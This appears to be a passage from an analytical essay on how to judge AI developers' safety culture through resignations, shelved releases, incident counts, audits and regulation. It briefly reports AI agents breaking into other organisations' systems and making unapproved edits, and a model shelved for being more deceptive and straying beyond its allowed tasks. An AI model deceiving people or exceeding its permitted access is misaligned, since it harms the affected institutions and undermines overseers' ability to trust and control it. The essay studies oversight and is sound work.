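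People's reasons for resigning also vary. Brundage wrote that he thought he could be more effective outside, which someone could also say on leaving a well-run company. *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026) described a wave of public resignations that February and included Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who announced in the *New York Times* that she was leaving OpenAI. A tally of "safety resignations" would count her alongside Leike, even though her essay dealt mainly with advertising in ChatGPT.

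People disagree most about whether money motivates those who leave. After the 2024 departures, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued that the leavers had given up large salaries and put their shares at risk, so they could hardly be raising the alarm for money. Some readers of Robinson's essay drew the opposite conclusion. According to 爱范儿, one wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Another joked that people find a moral compass once they are rich enough that their grandchildren won't need to work. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm and wrote that the decision to speak was his alone.

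Both sides have a point, because some people lose more by speaking out than others. A warning is more convincing when the speaker stands to lose a lot by giving it. But if only rich people can afford to give one, many honest critics will be rich too, which is roughly how one of Robinson's defenders replied. Neither argument settles whether launches left too little time for safety work. A speaker's shareholdings matter when a claim rests on the speaker's word, and much less when others can check it.

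Companies can also make speaking up riskier. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust its work required. TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, accepted that safety researchers cannot have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but objected that OpenAI had not said what kind of information it meant. Without that detail, neither outsiders nor staff who are deciding whether to speak up can tell whether OpenAI was protecting secrets or punishing dissent.

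Fear of punishment can reverse the ranking that an assessor would get by counting critics. Take two hypothetical companies with 500 technical staff each:

| | Open company | Closed company |
|---|---|---|
| Staff seriously worried about safety | 100 | 300 |
| Worried staff who leave (10 per cent) | 10 | 30 |
| Leavers who speak in public | 50 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Public critics | 5 | about 1 |

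The closed company has three times as many worried employees but a fifth as many public critics. Journalists would widen this gap, since a new critic of a famous company can be sure of an audience. The absence of public critics is therefore almost no evidence of a good culture, at least until an assessor knows what happens to people who speak out.

Departures are evidence about a company, but they also change it. When several senior safety researchers leave within a few months, whatever their reasons, the remaining team has less experience and influence. An assessor could reasonably lower the company's score for that loss without drawing any conclusion about its values.

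### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the launch, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), published on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

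This is bad news on an outcome measure, because OpenAI had trained a deceptive model, but good news on a governance measure, because somebody ran the tests, the results reached people with the power to stop the release, and those people gave up the launch.

A composite score can cancel the whole event out. Suppose OpenAI had 60 points out of 100 for outcomes and 60 for governance, with equal weights. An assessor takes 20 points off outcomes for the failed tests and adds 20 to governance for the decision:

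(40 + 80) ÷ 2 = 60

If the company had skipped the tests and released the model, both scores and the total would have stayed at 60 until somebody noticed the deception. The score therefore gives no way to tell a company that found a serious problem and acted on it from one that never looked.

A better approach is to ask which kind of company would be more likely to produce the event. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of a careful developer's models have a serious alignment problem, and that it finds and shelves 80 per cent of those. A careless developer has the problem in 40 per cent of its models and shelves a tenth of them. The chance that a given model ends up on the shelf is:

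- careful developer: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- careless developer: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04

A shelved model is four times as likely to come from the careful developer as from the careless one. An assessor who first thought a company equally likely to be careful or careless should be 80 per cent confident that it is careful after it shelves a model, even though the failure is twice as common at the careless developer.

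The result depends heavily on the last figure. If outside pressure led the careless developer to shelve 40 per cent of its bad models, its chance would also be 0.16, and the event would be no help in telling which kind of company it was. OpenAI was under a lot of pressure that week. Its agents had attacked other organisations' systems over the summer, Coxon's warning was recent, and AI executives were about to sign a voluntary safety pledge at the White House. The same decision made under less pressure would have been stronger evidence about the company's culture.

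Robinson could fairly say that the episode supports him too. A company that relies on tests at the end of development will sometimes build a model it can't release, and when it is rushing, somebody will eventually be tempted to release it anyway. OpenAI could reply that its tests and its decision worked as they should. Both could be right, since a company can have a good final check and still need it because its culture is hurried.

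Shelving a release also protects only against dangers that begin with release. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, was unreleased. According to The News International, OpenAI also stopped training its most advanced models that autumn. That addresses more of the risk but is a bigger sacrifice for the company.

How much credit OpenAI deserves also depends on whether it holds the next model to the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Relaxing that standard would undo much of the delay's value. An outsider would need to see the pass mark for both models to know whether it had changed.

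### More incidents, or more searching

Incident counts are ambiguous in the same way. After the summer's events, OpenAI notified more than 100 institutions about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Bot Mutiny reports that the company was searching 50 petabytes of records for more, at a cost of over $500,000 a day. A developer that had not searched would have had far fewer incidents to report.

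The number that a company reports is the product of three others:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share found × share disclosed

Suppose a company discloses every incident it finds. In one year it has 40 incidents and finds 30 per cent of them, so it reports 12. The next year it has 30 incidents but finds 80 per cent, so it reports 24. The reported count has doubled even though the number of incidents has fallen by a quarter. An outcome measure that penalised the company for this increase would give it a reason to stop looking for incidents.

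This shouldn't excuse a high count. The incidents did happen, and OpenAI had to search old records to find some of them, which suggests that its monitoring missed them at the time. The delay between an incident and its discovery may be a better measure than the count, because a company can't easily shorten the delay by searching less, as long as outsiders sometimes find incidents too.

Outsiders' discoveries can also help to estimate how many incidents nobody has found. Ecologists do something similar to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, return them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. If a company finds 40 incidents, outsiders independently find 10, and 8 are on both lists, the company has found about 80 per cent of those that outsiders could check. The estimated total is:

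40 × 10 ÷ 8 = 50

If only 2 were on both lists, the estimate would be 200, and the company's 40 would look much worse.

The method works only if the two searches are independent and every incident is about equally easy to find. But outsiders are more likely to notice an agent that disrupts a website than one that quietly copies a file. Outsiders do seem to have found some incidents on their own. The Wikimedia Foundation, for example, said that agents it believes OpenAI operated had made unapproved edits to its wikis. But many of the affected institutions learned about their incidents from OpenAI. Their reports would all match the company's list no matter how many incidents it had missed, so an assessor would have to exclude them.

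## Inspection from inside: auditors, regulators and required disclosure

Outsiders have been unable since 2024 to establish how much computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team received, but someone with access to the company's records could find out. Inspectors in nuclear power, banking and aviation have this kind of access. AI developers have granted little so far, though new laws and promises may change that.

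### The late test from inside

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) sorts the sources a reviewer could use into four groups. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how it carries out its policies. Operational sources include staff interviews, message threads and meetings the reviewer observes. Technical sources include test results and system logs.

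Homewood and colleagues warn that structural sources give no insight into safety culture and that procedural ones miss habits nobody writes down. A reviewer who wants to learn about culture therefore needs operational sources, which take up more of the staff's time and can expose more secrets. In the example of the late test, these are some of the things a reviewer could look up or ask about:

| Question | Where to look | How the evidence can mislead |
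|---|---|---|
| Did anybody object to the launch, and who overruled them? | Committee minutes and the messages sent before the meeting | Minutes may give only the decision |
| How long did the testers have? | Project schedules and the dates in test logs | Some of the time may have gone on waiting for a working model |
| What do managers reward? | Bonus criteria and promotion files | Managers may ignore the written criteria |
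| What happened to reported concerns? | The log of reports, with dates and outcomes | Staff may raise serious concerns only in conversation |

Internal evidence can change how a reviewer interprets a fact that outsiders already know. Suppose the safety committees at two companies each approved all of the last 20 launches, so both committees look like rubber stamps. At the first company, internal messages show that testers asked for more time before eight of the launches and got it six times, so most of these disputes were settled before the committee met. Nobody at the second company asked for more time, so only the first has shown that it will delay a launch, although a reviewer would still want to know why it refused two of the requests.

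### Nuclear plants, banks and Boeing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at the country's nuclear plants, where they can read each plant's own records of faults and attend its meetings. When they find a failing, they rate how much it matters for safety, then look for what contributed to it most. They may label the failing with a "cross-cutting aspect", such as a habit of pressing ahead when unsure. These aspects are called cross-cutting because one habit could affect pumps, paperwork and emergency planning. If the same label keeps recurring at a plant, the NRC can raise it as a separate issue.

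The labels don't change a plant's overall rating, which depends on how serious the findings are and on figures such as unplanned shutdowns. The NRC treats culture as an explanation for faults it has already counted, so giving culture its own weight would count those faults twice. But a bad culture gets no label until it produces a fault that an inspector notices. The NRC examines a plant's culture directly only when the plant's rating falls a long way, and it expects the worst-rated plants to commission an independent assessment.

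The NRC gave culture more attention in its inspections from 2006, after a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had considered Davis-Besse a good performer. It had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but it let the owner wait until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made that decision largely to spare the owner expense. The NRC's access to the plant did not help much while the NRC was under the same kind of pressure it was supposed to look for in plants.

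Nobody has shown that the labels make plants safer. Unplanned shutdowns had already fallen sharply in the 1990s, before the change. The regulator also applies the system to every plant, so there is no comparison group.

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, began supervising behaviour and culture at banks and insurers after the financial crisis and hired organisational psychologists to help. They read board papers, survey and interview the people involved in important decisions, and sit in on board meetings to see who speaks, whether anybody challenges the chief executive and how the others react. At an AI developer, such a supervisor could watch the safety committee discuss the eight days.

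There is little public evidence on whether this works, partly because the central bank keeps its findings about individual institutions confidential. One discouraging case is ING, the largest Dutch bank, which paid €775 million in 2018 to settle charges that it had failed to prevent money laundering between 2010 and 2016. Prosecutors said it had put business ahead of compliance. The central bank was supervising culture for most of that period, but outsiders don't know whether its psychologists examined the part of ING involved.

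The inspection of Boeing is much better documented. Congress ordered it after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A panel of 24 experts began work in early 2023 and published its report in February 2024. The experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, studied seven surveys and carried out over 250 interviews across six Boeing sites.

The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. The company's procedures for managing safety changed often and confused the staff who were supposed to follow them. Employees also doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

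Some Boeing employees check aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing had reorganised their management to make interference harder. The panel agreed that this had helped, but found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs first, neither of which an organisation chart would show.

On 5 January 2024, seven weeks before the report came out, a panel covering an unused doorway blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Workers had removed the panel at the factory for a repair, and the aircraft left without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. The experts did not investigate this accident, but confusion about procedures could lead to one like it. Their diagnosis looks sound, though it came too late to prevent the accident. Nobody can say how much safer the report has made Boeing, because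 the FAA limited production and increased its own inspections in the same months.

### Measure 8.3 of the European code

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to fulfil them. Under Measure 8.3, companies that sign it "will promote a healthy risk culture". They must also take appropriate steps so that the people responsible for severe risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The measure lists seven examples of signs that a company's risk culture is healthy:

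- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework clearly to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about severe risks.
- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks are independent enough to do so without bias.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.
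- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about severe risks that they have good reason to believe.

Several of these signs would be hard to fake with a well-written policy. An assessor needs survey results to verify the fourth and a log of reports to verify the fifth, and the public scorecards have neither. But the seven signs are examples joined by "and/or", so a company could cite its annual email about whistleblowing and say little about the rest.

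The Code is more definite about governance. Measure 8.1 describes an arrangement that is presumed sufficient, in which the executive who monitors severe risks does not also run research or product development. Measure 8.2 requires the company's leadership to oversee whether the people responsible for these risks have appropriate resources, including computing power. That requirement would cover a dispute like the one over the Superalignment team's share of computing power.

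The Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, according to a statement by the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter that contains Measure 8.3, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

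artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them. Four months is too short a time to tell how the Commission's AI Office will use these powers on something as hard to define as culture.

The AI Office can at least ask for evidence that is unavailable for any scorecard. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* have to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management and show them to the office on request, but they may compile this information after the request arrives. An account of the late test written for a regulator a year afterwards would be worth much less than the messages staff sent that week.

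The rules on incidents also produce useful evidence about internal risk management. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and the report must give the date the incident began. If a company that met this deadline reports 60 days after the incident began, it took at least 55 days to learn that its model was involved. The AI Office could compare these delays across companies.

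### SB 53 and the people it protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal governance. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the law. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. So if a company promises in its framework that a committee can stop a launch, the state can now seek a penalty if the company breaks that promise. The law does not require an outside audit to check whether the company keeps it.

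Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office also receives summaries from large developers of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public cannot demand to see these documents.

The law's whistleblower protection covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against these employees for reporting that it has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. The protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send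 monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter.

The tester who found the fault would be one of the protected employees. An unfinished test that looks harmless might not amount to a specific and substantial danger, but launching before it is finished could violate the company's framework and therefore the law. A salesperson who overheard the argument would have to rely on older, more general protections. The quarterly reports could matter more than either employee's protections, because directors who receive them can no longer claim they weren't told.

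### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor who also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these. The arrangement closely resembles the three lines of defence.

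The Accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The wording on boards is weaker, as the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same January date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

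A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract because, as Stan points out, the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. The pledges are voluntary. Mascellino reports that President Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms similarly.

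The Accord asks auditors to assess whether a company's controls work, while the White House statement in December referred to monitoring model safety. Under either description, auditors could finish their work without asking whether anyone feels able to delay a launch. Even so, the Accord is a step forward for governance. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence that leading developers had the risk committees and internal audit teams that experts wanted. All six companies will have something similar by February if they keep their word.

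### "Procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes"

Homewood and colleagues propose reviews that would check whether a company complies with its own safety framework. They distinguish these from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. A company with a weak framework could pass a compliance review every year and still fail an adequacy review.

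By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had both committed to compliance reviews. In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic commits to a third-party review about once a year, covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, but the current version still contains those words.

An earlier review, which Anthropic carried out on itself, shows how much this limit matters. In October 2024 Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show what it can do, such as prompting it to reason step by step.

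The late tests clearly breached procedure, but Anthropic says its teams used the extra days to improve them, which is roughly what a careful company would do in the late-test example. The missing techniques are more worrying because a test without them can make a dangerous model look safe. A reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic had run the required tests on time would have caught the delay but could easily have overlooked the missing techniques.

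Anthropic responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushing them. The change may well have been sensible, but it also made the rule easier to follow. An auditor checking procedural compliance would apply the new interval, whereas someone studying the company's culture would want to know who asked for the change and whether anyone argued against it.

The current policy adds a second kind of external review, which covers substance. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, and outside reviewers may comment publicly on whether the reasoning is sound and where they disagree. This review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the company has withheld important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and it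 must approve the reviewers.

Together, the two reviews could cover whether Anthropic followed its procedures and whether it judged the risks well. Both could still miss problems in the company's culture. If a tester had doubts about a result and kept quiet, the procedures would be in order and the risk report would be convincing.

Anthropic has separate arrangements for that problem. The board receives a quarterly update on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy. In March 2026 the company published a revised reporting policy that also lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. This could help people like those in AIWI's survey who were not confident they could tell whether something they had seen was serious. An auditor could count the inquiries and ask what happened to them, but the policy does not specify that the annual review will do so.

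Completed reviews are rare. METR reviewed the substance of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. In October 2025, METR published its view that the report's overall conclusion was right, but it objected to parts of the argument. Anthropic's public log of policy developments has no entry up to May 2026 for a completed third-party compliance review, though one could have taken place in private.

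### How far an auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that audits cover a whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Its lead author is Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024. Auditors would get access to governance records, figures on how the company divides its computing power, and staff interviews. They would periodically reassess matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and return after a serious incident or major release.

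The proposal grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the first, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine more of the organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had materially deceived them. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

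Conclusions about culture would need at least the second level. Homewood and colleagues also offer companies a choice of depth, and their "minimalist" version uses only structural sources such as organisation charts and board minutes. A company that chose this version could truthfully announce that an outside firm had reviewed its compliance, even if the firm had never spoken to a tester.

Few organisations have all the skills this work needs. Homewood and colleagues rate the four biggest accounting firms highly for experience of compliance reviews and poorly for knowledge of advanced AI, and they rate specialist testing organisations such as METR the other way round. They suggest that the two kinds work together. Neither kind is an obvious expert on culture, and the Dutch central bank turned to psychologists for that expertise.

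### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may go easy on them to keep the contract. The problem could be worse in AI because there are so few clients. An auditor that offends one of the Accord's six signatories risks losing a sixth of that market. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors that the Accord requires. The question is fair, though she runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in stricter rules about who may carry them out.

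The best evidence on auditor independence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally hired the firms that audited their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

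The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. It also depended on a second team being able to measure the same chimney and compare the readings, and a judgement about culture is harder to recheck. A central fund might make auditors of AI developers less afraid of losing a client, but lenient auditors would still be difficult to catch.

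*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends several other protections, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Anthropic already bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its risk reports, and says reviewers should not depend entirely on AI developers for their income. Its policy does not apply these rules to the annual compliance review.

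### Staged evidence and checklists

If a company knows an auditor is coming, managers can coach staff before interviews and choose which decisions the auditor sees. Homewood and colleagues add that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

An audit is more likely to find ignored objections if the auditor chooses the sample. Suppose a company made 50 release decisions and managers ignored a serious objection in five of them. If the company selects ten decisions for the auditor to examine, it can leave out all five. If the auditor picks ten at random, the chance of including at least one of the five is 69 per cent, and with 20 it rises to 93 per cent. Random selection works only if the company has a complete list of its decisions and the objections left some trace.

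Tidying up for an audit also has benefits. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. If a company gives testers a proper schedule only because an auditor will check it, the testers still benefit. Inspectors who arrive unannounced, or who work on site all year as in the nuclear industry, can find out whether such improvements last.

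A related objection is that auditors need questions they can answer consistently, which tends to reduce culture to a checklist. One way to run a compliance review is to turn each promise into specific controls and mark them yes or no. Homewood and colleagues give the example of whether the company holds a check-in meeting about its safety argument after each release. The company would get a yes even if nobody dared to speak at the meeting.

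Checklists are still useful for governance, where many questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether the risk officer also runs a product team. For culture, the Boeing panel's approach looks more promising. The panel compared what the company had written down with what employees said about their work, and reported where the two differed. Such a report depends more on the panel's judgement, and another panel might have worded some findings differently, but it contains information that a list of controls would not have produced.

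### Findings that outsiders cannot compare

Auditors with deeper access can usually publish less. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, for example, sends teams to review its members' plants, and a plant may disclose that it was reviewed, but the findings stay confidential. Homewood and colleagues think confidentiality can make managers and staff more open with reviewers. They also describe the danger of leaks, citing a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

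A confidential audit, though, may be less useful than a mediocre scorecard to an outsider choosing between two developers. California's attorney general will publish summaries of whistleblower reports every year from 2027, but these will also be of limited use for comparing developers because they will combine the figures from all companies.

Secrecy also weakens the pressure to fix problems. Boeing's critics could quote the panel's findings because Congress had wanted a public report, but an AI developer can ignore a damning private audit unless its board or a regulator insists on changes. Sending the full report to the board and the regulator would preserve some of that pressure without exposing technical secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving it to boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

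It also recommends that public versions follow a standard structure and state the audit's scope and level of assurance. Suppose two developers both announce in 2027 that they have passed an external audit, but one auditor read the board's minutes and the other interviewed 60 members of staff. Readers would learn of this difference from a standard statement, even if every finding remained secret.
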